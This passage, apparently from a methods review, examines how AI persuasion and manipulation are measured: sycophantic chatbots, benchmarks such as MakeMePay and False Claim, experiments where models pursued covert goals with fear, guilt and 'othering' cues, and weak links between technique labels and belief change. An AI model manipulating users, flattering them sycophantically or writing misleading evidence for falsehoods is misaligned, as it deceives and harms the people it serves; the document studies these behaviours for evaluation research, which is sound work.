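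This is probably because even a chatbot that favours the user's side mentions some arguments for the other. About 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the person's leaning. With the more sycophantic chatbot, that share rose to 77%, and the two groups no longer moved significantly closer together. More sycophancy therefore affected decisions, but it didn't push people further apart than if they had never chatted.

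The share of supporting arguments predicted people's decisions better than ratings of agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. This comparison is only correlational, but it suggests that an annotator who wants to predict a chatbot's influence should record which side its arguments favour before counting its compliments.

The chats lasted at most four minutes, and most of the decisions were fairly abstract. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm in areas closer to people's identities, such as politics or personal conflicts. But their results show that a chatbot can be measurably sycophantic and still draw people away from their initial leaning, so a high rate of sycophantic replies is poor evidence that users are becoming more entrenched.

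### Controls for persuasion coding

Persuasion researchers could borrow the method of comparing users with opposite opinions. Suppose they ask a chatbot the same question twice, once as a user who leans towards option A and once as a user who leans towards option B, and record what share of its arguments favour A. The figures in this table are invented to show four possible patterns:

| User leans towards A | User leans towards B | What the chatbot is doing |
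|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | Siding with each user |
| 20% | 80% | Supplying the side each user left out |
| 80% | 80% | Favouring A whoever asks |
| 50% | 50% | Giving both users a balanced account |

All four chatbots give reasons, so a judge could label every reply "logical appeal" and report an any-technique rate of 100% in each row. Comparing the replies to the two users shows differences that this rate doesn't capture. The second pattern resembles that of the small model Chang and colleagues tested, which seems to have argued for whichever side its user doubted.

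The third pattern is ambiguous because a chatbot with an agenda would produce it, but so would an honest one if the evidence strongly favoured A. Researchers would need questions with known answers to distinguish the two, and should report arguments for true and false conclusions separately.

Asking the question without stating an opinion would add a useful baseline. If a chatbot gives someone with doubts the same account it gives everyone else, it isn't tailoring its arguments to overcome those doubts. This wouldn't settle the case of Ana and Ben, because an explanation the chatbot gives to everyone can still persuade the person who doubted it.

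Tone needs its own control. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compares chatbots that affirm the user, stay neutral or challenge them, all with identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. Persuasion researchers could tell a model to be equally warm and confident in every condition, and vary only whether it is given the goal of changing the user's mind. If a judge scored these conditions about the same, the differences it found without this control may have come from tone.

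These comparisons are easy to set up with simulated users, but a log of real conversations contains only one version of each exchange. Auditors could resend a sample of the logged questions to the same model with the user's opinion removed or reversed, if the company still offers that model.

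## Whether different persuasion measures rank models the same way

Researchers can also run several measures of persuasion on the same models and compare the rankings. If one measure ranks a model first and another ranks it last, they can't both reflect how persuasive the model is in general.

### Separating noise from real disagreement

Comparing how the measures rank models is a test of convergent validity. If the rankings reliably disagreed, that would show that the measures don't all capture the same thing, though agreement wouldn't prove that they capture persuasion.

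Before drawing that conclusion, researchers have to rule out random error. They can estimate a test's reliability by splitting its items into two random halves and checking how well the models' scores on the two halves match. They then divide the correlation between two tests by the highest value their reliabilities allow:

corrected correlation = ρ / √(r_a r_b)

Here ρ is the observed correlation, and r_a and r_b are the two reliabilities. If ρ is 0.25 and both reliabilities are 0.3, the corrected correlation is 0.83, so the tests may be measuring much the same thing with a lot of random error. If ρ is the same but the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the corrected correlation is only 0.29, and random error can't explain the disagreement.

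The correction doesn't remove consistent biases, which affect both halves of a test alike.

### Nine methods and fifteen models

Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published methods to a common setup and ran them on fifteen LLMs, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. In seven of the methods, the model tries to persuade another LLM, which acts as the listener. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini as the listener throughout and GPT-4o as the judge wherever a method needed one.

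In one method, a model defends a wrong answer in a debate. The researchers left this method out of most of the analysis because its reliability was 0.74, below their threshold of 0.80. The table lists the other eight methods, starting with the five they class as rational persuasion, followed by the three they class as manipulation. The final column shows how closely each ranking follows the models' general capability, which they measured with a knowledge and reasoning test and an instruction-following test.

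| Method | What the model has to do | What determines its score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a social or political claim | The listener's rating of the claim | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | A judge's comparison with GPT-4's justification | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | The listener's stated intentions | 0.63 |
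| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | A model trained on human comparisons | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into something harmless | A judge's rating of effectiveness | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a codeword without noticing | Whether the trick works | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Con the listener into donating money | The amount donated | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince the listener of a false fact | The listener's answer | −0.57 |

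The average rank correlation between these eight methods was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Correcting for unreliability raised it only to 0.29, far below 0.7, a common benchmark for two measures of the same thing. The uncorrected average is quite uncertain, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.50, but even 0.50 would be modest agreement.

The smallest models were generally the least persuasive, whichever method was used. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation between methods was 0.00. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but safety rules are mainly aimed at these models, and their order seems to depend heavily on the test used.

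The five rational persuasion methods agreed moderately with each other (0.56). The three manipulation methods showed almost no agreement with each other (0.03) or with the rational persuasion methods (0.06). For example, Claude Fable 5.1 came first or second on four of the five rational persuasion methods and last or second to last on all three manipulation methods.

### Ability and willingness

Claude Fable 5.1 scored poorly on manipulation partly because it refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every episode of MakeMePay. In the main analysis, a refusal scores zero, the same as an attempt that has no effect. Leaving out refusals and empty replies raised the average correlation between methods from 0.25 to 0.34.

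This adjustment misses models that decline without saying so, which happened often in False Claim. The original task comes from *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A model receives a false statement, such as "the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris" (he worked in Munich), and has to write misleading evidence for it. In Dementaviciute and colleagues' version, the model writes one paragraph with each of 11 persuasion strategies, and its score is how often the listener then gives the false answer.

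GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it did support the claim, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. If its corrections never convinced the listener of the false claim, its overall score would be about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. A model with the median success rate and the study's lowest rate of declining, 12%, would score 0.88 × 0.63, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore rank below that model on overall score, despite its higher success rate, because it supported the false claim less often.

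Models' willingness to do this task largely determined their ranking. Models that declined more often, directly or indirectly, scored lower (a correlation of −0.81). When the researchers counted only paragraphs that supported the false claim, the method's average correlation with the other methods rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

The 91% may exaggerate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, since a model that declines most claims may be left with the ones easiest to defend. To measure ability properly, researchers would need a version that attempts every claim. Developers can test such a version before the model's final safety training, but outside researchers usually can't.

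A low manipulation score therefore doesn't show that a model is unable to manipulate people, and it doesn't necessarily show good intentions in other situations. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026) points out that a test that uses only openly manipulative requests and counts refusal as low risk can't show how the model would behave under subtler pressure. Tests of whether a model attempts persuasion, like the one by Kowal and colleagues, directly measure willingness but not whether the attempts succeed.

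### General capability

The rational persuasion methods may agree partly because they all give more capable models higher scores. Subjective Opinion correlated with capability at 0.90, and Reduce Meat at 0.63. If capability were all the two had in common, they would correlate at about 0.57 (0.90 × 0.63). The observed correlation was 0.56, and it fell to −0.01 once the researchers removed the effect of capability.

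Removing the effect of capability lowered the average correlation across all eight methods from 0.25 to 0.15. But it raised the correlation between False Claim and Reduce Meat from −0.11 to 0.39. More capable models declined the False Claim task more often, which had hidden some of its agreement with the other methods.

The lower figure may understate how far the methods agree about persuasion. A model has to reason well and follow instructions to argue well, so controlling for capability may also remove some real differences in persuasive skill. But if two tests agree only as much as their correlations with capability predict, their agreement is weak evidence that either one measures anything specific to persuasion.

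### How far to trust the comparison

The overall finding of weak agreement seems fairly secure, because every method used the same listener and judge, which should, if anything, have made the rankings more alike.

The division between rational persuasion and manipulation is much less certain. Three manipulation methods give only three pairs to compare. The researchers also tried 18 ways of grouping the methods, so one could easily look good by chance. The p-value for this division was 0.036 before correcting for the number of groupings and 0.39 after, and none of the other groupings was significant after correction either. The division also depends on classing Benign Request as rational persuasion, although the instructions for that task list 15 manipulative strategies the model can use.

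Simulated listeners are another weakness. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight LLMs on 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people say which replies changed their minds. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's view and the other hadn't. The LLMs played the poster and judged each reply, but their agreement with the real posters (kappa) was only 0.08 to 0.18. The LLMs agreed with each other considerably more, which suggests that switching to a different simulated listener isn't a strong check.

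These figures may understate how well LLMs judge persuasiveness in general, because a poster may never have read a reply counted as a failure, and it's hard for anyone to predict what will convince a particular stranger. But Chen and colleagues also found that LLMs gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A ranking based on simulated listeners could therefore favour models whose techniques work better on other LLMs than on people.

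Using human judges doesn't make the measures agree. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) compared two measures on 192 debates about UK politics involving 13 people and nine versions of LLMs. When human raters chose the more persuasive side, the LLMs took the top nine places. When formal debating rules determined the logical winner, the LLMs ranked substantially lower. Both measures used the same transcripts, so differences in the task can't explain the gap. The raters may have been responding to polish, or the formal rules may leave out things that reasonably persuade people.

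### Other comparisons of rankings

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in six simulated environments. They compared how the models ranked in five of these environments when the instructions permitted manipulation, and found an average correlation of 0.055 between the rankings. The model that was most manipulative in a debate was the least manipulative as a salesperson. They conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate.

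That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence does not establish it. With only six models, a rank correlation between two unrelated tests has a standard error of about 0.45, so individual correlations are weak evidence. Some of the scores are also doubtful measures of manipulation, which Zaman and colleagues define as influencing someone by distorting, withholding or structuring information. Their score in one game is the share of tokens a model keeps back from a common pool, and in another it is how strongly the model favours a candidate in its private ratings. These scores measure selfishness or bias, and there is no strong reason to expect them to correlate with the rate of misleading sales answers.

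Desai and colleagues studied 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests meant to measure the same concept often correlated weakly. Tests of different capabilities correlated too strongly. For example, rankings on a reasoning benchmark matched those on a knowledge benchmark about as well as they matched those on another reasoning benchmark. Persuasion tests could likewise disagree with each other, and some could mostly measure capability.

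In one clear success, the rankings showed that over-refusal tests capture a failure that refusal tests miss, as they were designed to. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones, so scores on the two kinds of test moved in opposite directions.

Persuasion measures can agree weakly even when each is sound. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that needn't correlate with one another. Persuasiveness may be similar, since a model can be good at changing political opinions and poor at running a con. Each test could then be valid for its own task, but researchers couldn't substitute one for another.

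### What follows for technique coding

The nine methods mostly score success, such as whether the listener changes an answer or hands over money. Because they disagree, there is no single ranking of persuasiveness for a technique count to match, and researchers who want to validate a count have to say which kind of persuasion it should predict. The disagreement is not direct evidence against technique coding, since none of the methods counts technique labels.

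*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. It measured how often eight models refused unethical persuasion tasks and how heavily they used 15 unethical strategies when they accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, but it used unethical strategies significantly more in the tasks it accepted. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each model's strategy score covers only the tasks that model accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the judge, so it rated its own conversations. Still, the result suggests that a refusal rate can't substitute for a technique count.

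Technique counts and success scores can also rate the same text in opposite ways. When GPT-5.6 Sol corrects a false claim, it usually gives reasons, and a judge using the 40-technique list would probably label them "logical appeal". The same paragraph scores zero on False Claim. So a model that always corrected falsehoods could have a very high technique rate and the lowest possible persuasion score.

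The audit by Poungpeth and colleagues could support only a weak ranking test because its any-technique rate is saturated. Rates of individual techniques do vary between its five models, but with so few models, only a perfect match between two rankings would be statistically significant on the usual two-sided test.

Rankings may also depend on which LLM is the judge. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven LLMs scored the same texts on a range of qualities. Their scores correlated at 0.52 on average, with 0.85 for sentiment and 0.32 for integrity. If agreement on technique labels is closer to the level for integrity than for sentiment, two judges could rank the same chatbots quite differently.

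A better test would code the techniques in conversations from all nine methods, each of which already has an outcome score. Researchers could then hold capability constant by comparing conversations by the same model on the same task, and analyse refusals separately. Comparing only the models' averages could be misleading, because a technique might help every time a model uses it but still be most common in models whose frequent refusals lower their scores.

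## Correlations between detected techniques and belief change

If technique labels identify influence, people should change their minds more in conversations with more labels. Testing this requires conversations with real people whose beliefs were recorded before and after. The audit behind the 99.96% figure can't test it, because an LLM played the users and the any-technique rate is too close to 100% to correlate with much. Other researchers have compared labels with people's later beliefs or actions and found mostly weak or hard-to-interpret relationships.

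### Manipulative cues in Google DeepMind's study

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. About a third of the 10,101 participants turned over six cards with one-sided information. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. In both AI conditions, the researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as turning the participant against a policy. They also told it to use specific manipulative cues in one condition, and not to deceive people or invent misinformation in the other.

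The policy questions included whether police should use live facial recognition in public. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a safer fund and a riskier one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements. A belief counted as "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned the model's way moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. It counted as "flipped" if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint. The table shows the share of eligible participants with each outcome.

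| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
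| Finance: invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

An LLM judge checked only the policy conversations for the eight cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering" (casting other people as outsiders or disparaging them). Replies contained cues more than three times as often when the model had the instructions, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two AI conditions.

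Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative cues doesn't necessarily make a model more successful. That conclusion is reasonable, but the results are also consistent with a moderate effect. If every conversation had five replies and cues occurred independently in each, about 84% of conversations would contain a cue when the model was instructed to use them, compared with 37% when it wasn't. If encountering a cue made people ten percentage points more likely to change sides, the two conditions would differ by only about five points. The observed difference was about three points, and with this many participants the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to +10 points.

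The instructions made a clearer difference in the health experiments, where 55% of people changed sides when the model was told to use cues, compared with 41% when it wasn't. Nobody counted the cues in those conversations, so it's unclear whether they caused the difference.

In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while othering and making people distrust their surroundings, such as the news media, were associated with more change in belief. A total count would combine cues with opposite associations, so it could be unrelated to belief change even if each cue were related to it.

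These correlations are exploratory. With at least four cues and four outcomes, the researchers tested at least 16 correlations and didn't correct for the number of tests. Even if no cue had any effect, about one in 20 would look significant. The researchers also revised the results after discovering a data-filtering error.

In conversations with simulated users, the judge found cues in 64.5% of replies when the model was told to use them, 22.3% when it had only a covert goal, and 1.9% when its task was just to help the user decide. Unlike the any-technique rate in the 40-technique audit, this scheme can distinguish manipulation from ordinary help, at least when researchers know which is which. The rates in the first two conditions are more than double those with real participants, which suggests that audits with simulated users may overstate how often people encounter these cues.

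### Errors in the cue labels

To validate the judge, Akbulut and colleagues assembled 499 replies from 271 conversations and collected 5,401 annotations, along with labels from outside experts and their own team. On clear examples that experts had labelled, the judge had an accuracy of 0.948 and a precision of 0.928.

On a "challenge set", the judge's accuracy was only 0.573 and its precision 0.699. This set contained up to 100 replies per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it had many borderline cases but no obvious negatives. Two people labelled each reply. Neither these figures nor the earlier pair show how well the judge does on ordinary conversations, because the earlier set was unusually easy and the challenge set unusually hard. If the challenge-set figures pool all the replies, then in at least 18% of them the judge missed a cue that people saw.

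Experts then labelled a small part of the challenge set. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the non-experts. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the judge applies the cues more consistently, if conservatively, than non-experts do. That may be true, but 0.15 is still close to chance.

If a judge's mistakes are unrelated to belief change, the observed correlation between a cue and belief change is the true correlation multiplied by the correlation between the judge's labels and the correct labels. Suppose a cue occurs in 30% of conversations and its true correlation with belief change is 0.20. A judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would reduce the observed correlation to 0.14. If the cue occurred in only 2% of conversations, the same judge would reduce it to 0.06, because most of its flags would be wrong. Researchers need about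 190 conversations to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, but more than 2,000 to detect one of 0.06.

Random errors shrink a correlation without reversing it, though, so they can't explain why fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. Errors that depend on the outcome are a bigger problem. If the judge is shown that the user replied "You've convinced me", it may be more likely to flag a technique in the preceding message.

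### Manipulation detectors and hidden incentives

Shen and colleagues compared existing manipulation detectors directly with changes in belief, using their experiment with hidden incentives. The 1,035 participants, from the US and UK, talked to GPT-4o, which had a harmful incentive in two of the six conditions, a benign one in another two, and instructions to stay neutral in the other two. In a conversation with a hidden incentive, someone might ask whether to start investing while the chatbot tried to steer them towards risky investments. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average absolute change was 15.7 points.

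The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation on nine measures based on earlier work, including detectors of deception and mental manipulation. Eight of the nine were almost unrelated to the size of the belief change, with correlations between −0.049 and 0.039. With this many conversations, the margin of error is about 0.06, so these results are fairly strong evidence against even modest correlations. The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in belief change.

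The closest equivalent to an any-technique rate is a measure of whether a conversation contains *any* unethical strategy from a list. Its correlation with belief change was −0.023. The measure may have been saturated, since the conversations lasted five to ten exchanges and most of the chatbots were instructed to manipulate. Shen and colleagues don't report how many conversations it flagged, so readers can't check. Saturation here wouldn't explain why the other measures, including five-point ratings of truthfulness and fairness, also failed to correlate with belief change.

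The choice of outcome probably matters more. The researchers compared the scores with the size of the change and ignored its direction, so someone who recognised the persuasion and moved 20 points away from the harmful belief counts the same as someone who moved 20 points towards it. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful incentive. A detector could identify the conversations with a harmful incentive perfectly and still correlate weakly with the size of the change if people with neutral chatbots also changed their ratings a lot.

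LLMs seemed to do much better when they predicted the change directly. Four models were given each conversation and predicted the participant's final rating, and the predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. But these models were predicting the direction as well as the size of the change, and they were also given the starting rating, which is a large advantage. People who start near the top of a scale have little room to move up, and unusually high or low ratings tend to drift back towards the average. The changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points both before and after the conversation, the starting rating alone would correlate with the change at about −0.44, and a model could do as well as these four without the conversation.

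The models' errors suggest that they learned little from the text. Predicting no change for every participant would have given an average error of 15.7 points. Without personal information about the participant, GPT-4o was off by an average of 14.3 points and Llama 3.1 by 16.6. Shen and colleagues conclude that the conversations carry a meaningful signal about belief change, but to show this they would need to compare the models with a prediction based only on the starting rating.

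Labelling the individual tactics in such conversations is also difficult. Two trained annotators chose the same tactic for only 55% of 98 replies. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a team with some of the same researchers, adapted the chatbot with the harmful incentive and tested an LLM classifier on 100 of its replies. Two of the researchers agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.352 to 0.486), and the classifier barely agreed with them (0.010 to 0.106). Labels from such a classifier would probably not correlate with belief change even if the tactics worked very well.

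### Guilt in charity conversations

Donations are a more concrete outcome than ratings. *Persuasion for Good* (2019) introduced 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give part of their earnings from the task to Save the Children. Its ten-strategy coding scheme covered 300 of these conversations, and an early analysis linked only one strategy, giving information about the donation, to whether people gave. That analysis didn't correct for multiple tests, and with ten independent tests there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant even if no strategy is related to donating.

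In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) had three LLMs label all 10,600 of the persuaders' messages with 41 strategies. Unlike the 40-technique list, this scheme also had labels for greetings, acknowledgements and other messages that don't persuade. The main LLM judge used these labels for 44% of messages, so the share of messages flagged as persuasive was far below 100%.

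Of the 104 conversations in which that judge found an appeal to guilt, 32.7% ended in a donation, compared with 56.0% of the rest. The difference of about 23 percentage points remained significant after correction for 22 tests. The other two judges' labels gave almost the same difference, though those judges found such appeals in far fewer conversations and all three agreed on only 16.

Reciprocity, such as offering to match a donation, was associated with a higher donation rate (72.2% compared with 52.2%). But overall, the strategies used in a conversation were weak predictors of whether someone would donate. The 41 strategies fall into 11 categories, which accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation. Given one conversation that led to a donation and one that didn't, a model using only the categories would correctly identify the one that did about 58% of the time.

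The 23-point gap and the 1.5% figure are compatible because guilt appeared in only a tenth of the conversations. The scheme also groups guilt with other moral appeals, which appeared in 72% of them, and none of the 11 categories was significant on its own after correction. Merging labels into broad categories can therefore hide the strategy with the strongest association, and an any-technique rate merges all the labels into one.

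### Strategies in political conversations

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments on changes in political attitudes, with 19,145 participants in total. In the second experiment, four chatbots argued against each participant's view on raising the minimum wage or on college tuition for illegal immigrants.

The researchers gave GPT-5 mini a set of conversations from more and less persuasive conditions and asked what might explain the difference. They merged its suggestions into ten strategies rather than starting from an existing list. GPT-5.2 then rated how prominent each strategy was in 4,790 conversations, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each of four strategies, the table shows how much more people moved towards the chatbot's position, on a five-point attitude scale, with each extra point of prominence.

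| Strategy | Difference in attitude change |
|---|---|
| Calls to action | +0.379 |
| Named sources, evidence and numbers | +0.007 (not significant) |
| Hedging and acknowledging tradeoffs | −0.117 |
| Challenging or rebutting the user | −0.334 |

The result for evidence is especially relevant to the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues, because information-based techniques were the most common kind in its everyday replies. If these figures carry over, the labels that account for most of the audit's headline rate may be poor indicators of how far people's attitudes move. But the figures don't show that evidence is useless. In the study that produced them, randomly assigned instructions to rely on information helped some models persuade and hindered others.

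The list of strategies came from comparing conditions in the same experiments, so it may fit these conversations better than new ones. GPT-5.2 also read whole conversations, including the participants' messages, so a participant who argued back may have made the chatbot look more argumentative.

### Persuaders respond to resistance

Petrova et al. and Chen et al. both caution that their results aren't causal. The main problem is that a persuader chooses what to say next partly based on how the conversation is going.

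Suppose a persuader asks 1,000 people for a donation. Half are receptive and half are reluctant, and whatever the persuader says, 80% of the receptive people and 30% of the reluctant people will donate. The persuader tries guilt on 10 of the receptive people and 90 of the reluctant ones. Of these 100 people, 35 donate. Of the other 900, 515 donate, or 57%. Guilt has no effect on anyone in this example, but it seems to lower donations by 22 points because the persuader used it mostly on reluctant people. That is almost exactly the difference Petrova and colleagues found.

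The timing of the guilt appeals fits this explanation. When the first appeal came early in the conversation, 45.9% of people donated, compared with 34.3% when it came in the middle and 15.6% when it came late. A persuader who is still trying new approaches near the end is probably talking to someone who doesn't want to give. Only late guilt differed significantly from conversations without guilt, but the 37 conversations with early guilt are too few to rule out a real effect. The example only works if persuaders use guilt nine times as often on reluctant people, which is rather extreme, so guilt may well put some people off.

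Appeals to guilt were still associated with fewer donations after the researchers controlled for how positive and interested the other person sounded. This result isn't conclusive, because they averaged those ratings over the whole conversation. An appeal to guilt may itself have made the person sound less positive, so controlling for the ratings could hide part of its effect.

The positive associations have the same problem. The paper's example of reciprocity begins "That's great! Every bit helps", so the other person had apparently already agreed to donate. In the political conversations, a chatbot has more reason to suggest phoning a state representative once the user agrees, and more reason to rebut a user who keeps objecting. Chen and colleagues got nearly identical results when they compared only conversations with the same model and instructions, which rules out differences between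 models as the explanation but not differences between users.

Adaptation can also make a useless technique look effective. Smith and colleagues told their chatbot to back off when someone resisted. Compliant users would then receive more manipulation than resistant ones, and would probably also change their minds more. Participants who went along with the chatbot more often did shift further towards its goal (a correlation of 0.28). A persuader who gives up easily and one who keeps pushing could therefore produce opposite correlations between technique use and belief change, even if their techniques were equally ineffective.

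The same study shows how much a tactic's effect can depend on what the reader knows. All 488 participants talked to a chatbot with the same manipulative instructions, but about half, chosen at random, used an interface that pointed out its tactics and possible motives. This group's beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 points for the other participants. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and the chatbot's replies will have differed somewhat between the groups because participants answered it differently. Counting techniques would still miss most of this difference, because the count covers only what the chatbot wrote, not whether the reader was on guard.

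### Techniques that occur together

Persuaders rarely use one technique at a time. The charity conversations contained 4.4 strategies on average, and the instructions in the DeepMind study specified several cues. Suppose making people distrust the news media changes their beliefs, with a correlation of 0.20, while disparaging other groups has no effect. If the two cues correlate at 0.6, disparaging other groups will still correlate at 0.12 with belief change.

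Researchers can partly separate overlapping techniques by analysing them in the same model. Chen and colleagues analysed each strategy separately, so their ten figures can't be added together, and some may reflect other strategies. The DeepMind study also calculated its correlations one cue at a time.

Differences between groups can create similar problems. Akbulut and colleagues found that outcomes in India usually differed from those in the UK and US. If the model also used some cues more often in one country, those cues would correlate with belief change in the pooled data even if the cues had no effect in any country.

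The larger associations are less likely to be due to chance. The guilt result survived a strict correction for multiple tests, and the political estimates have narrow margins of error. But the correction doesn't help show whether the technique caused the change in belief or the persuader was reacting to that change.

### Manipulation that changes nobody's mind

Even if researchers solved all of these problems and still found no correlation, a technique count could be a valid measure of attempted manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues treat such attempts as harmful even when they fail, and call this harm "process harm". "Outcome harm" occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person.

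Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that only three bottles of a supplement are left when the warehouse is full, and she doesn't buy any. The chatbot still lied to her and pressured her, so "false urgency" is the right label, even though it wouldn't have helped predict what she did. Counting such attempts can be worthwhile even when they fail, just as police record attempted burglaries.

The outcome measures in the DeepMind study also capture harm imperfectly. Someone who changes their mind about high-speed rail because of a good argument counts the same as someone the model frightened into changing it. About 70% of the policy replies contained no cue even when the model had instructions to use them, so ordinary arguments may account for much of the persuasion. The researchers therefore call this outcome "persuasive efficacy", not "manipulative efficacy".

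A weak correlation with belief change therefore doesn't refute a measure of process harm, but such a measure still needs other evidence of validity. The drop to 1.9% when the model's task was only to help simulated users decide is good initial evidence. The experts' agreement of 0.15 with the judge is much less reassuring, since a count of attempts to bypass reasoning should match the attempts that people who study manipulation recognise.

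This defence also works only for labels that describe something wrong in itself, such as a false deadline, which wrongs the customer whether or not she believes it. It doesn't work for "logical appeal", because a true explanation of how a medicine works doesn't wrong the patient. Nor does it justify using cue counts as an early warning of influence. That would require a strong link between cues and outcomes, which Akbulut and colleagues didn't find.

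## Experiments that vary the technique or the information

When persuaders choose their own techniques, they may reserve guilt for the people who were least likely to donate anyway. An experimenter can rule this out by randomly choosing who hears the appeal. In the earlier example, guilt had no effect but seemed to lower donations by 22 percentage points. With random assignment, each group would be about half receptive and half reluctant people. About 55% of each group would then donate, and the gap would disappear.

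If a gap remained and was too large to be chance, something the experimenter changed must have caused it. But changing one technique in a text usually changes other things too, and any of them could be the cause.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether fear makes the explanation of Ben's medicine more persuasive, so she adds "Without it, you could be dead before you're sixty." The new version appeals to fear, but it is also longer and makes an extra claim. If more readers decide to take the medicine, the extra claim might be the reason.

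A matched rewrite keeps the claim and changes only the phrasing. The comparison version could end with "People who don't take it are more likely to die before sixty." The two endings differ mainly in tone, although the plain one may still frighten some readers. Researchers can check the match by counting the words and claims in each version and asking annotators whether the versions differ in any other technique.

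LLMs make it easy to rewrite text, but a model instructed to add fear may also add claims or drop caveats. An experiment that randomises the model's instructions therefore measures the combined effect of everything those instructions changed.

Even a perfectly matched pair tests only one appeal to fear, which may be a clumsy one, so researchers need several texts per technique. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2022), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, used 336 arguments, one for each of 14 rhetorical elements on each side of 12 UK policy issues. People read two arguments at a time and chose the more persuasive one. A multilevel model estimated the average strength of each element and how much individual arguments varied around it.

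Appeals to authority were among the strongest elements on average, while personal attacks and metaphors were the weakest. But these averages differed only modestly, and strength varied much more among arguments that used the same element. Some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments in the set. An annotator who correctly labels a reply "appeal to authority" therefore learns little about how persuasive it is.

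Blumenau and Lauderdale describe the rhetorical element as a "latent treatment", of which any one text is an example. Researchers can apply the same idea to texts that don't come in matched versions. They randomly assign people to read different texts, measure the features of each text, and estimate the effect of one feature while holding the other measured features constant. Random assignment makes the readers comparable but not the texts, so if frightening texts also tend to name more sources, and nobody measured the sources, the estimated effect of fear will include any effect of the sources. Researchers who use the data to discover which features matter should use half of it to find them and the other half to test them, because some features will appear to matter in the first half only by chance.

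### Small differences between human-written messages

Research on human-written messages suggests that the choice of technique usually matters little. Thirty meta-analyses, together covering 1,149 studies and about 280,000 participants, each compared two ways of writing a message, such as using a story or statistics, or a strong or weak threat. The median average effect was a correlation of 0.10, or a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations.

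The effects were also inconsistent. A prediction interval shows where the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. For 28 of the 30 choices, this interval included both positive and negative values, so the approach that was better on average could easily do worse in the next study. Taking the audience or the type of message into account didn't help much.

These figures compare one persuasive message with another, so they don't show that messages have little effect. Two versions of a leaflet could each move readers by ten points, and the difference between them would be zero. Researchers need to compare messages with and without a technique to find out whether it adds anything. They also need a group that reads no message on the subject to find out whether the message has any influence at all.

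Researchers often ask people how persuasive a message seems instead of measuring belief change. But in 151 comparisons of two messages, the one people rated as more persuasive was more effective only 58% of the time, which isn't significantly better than guessing.

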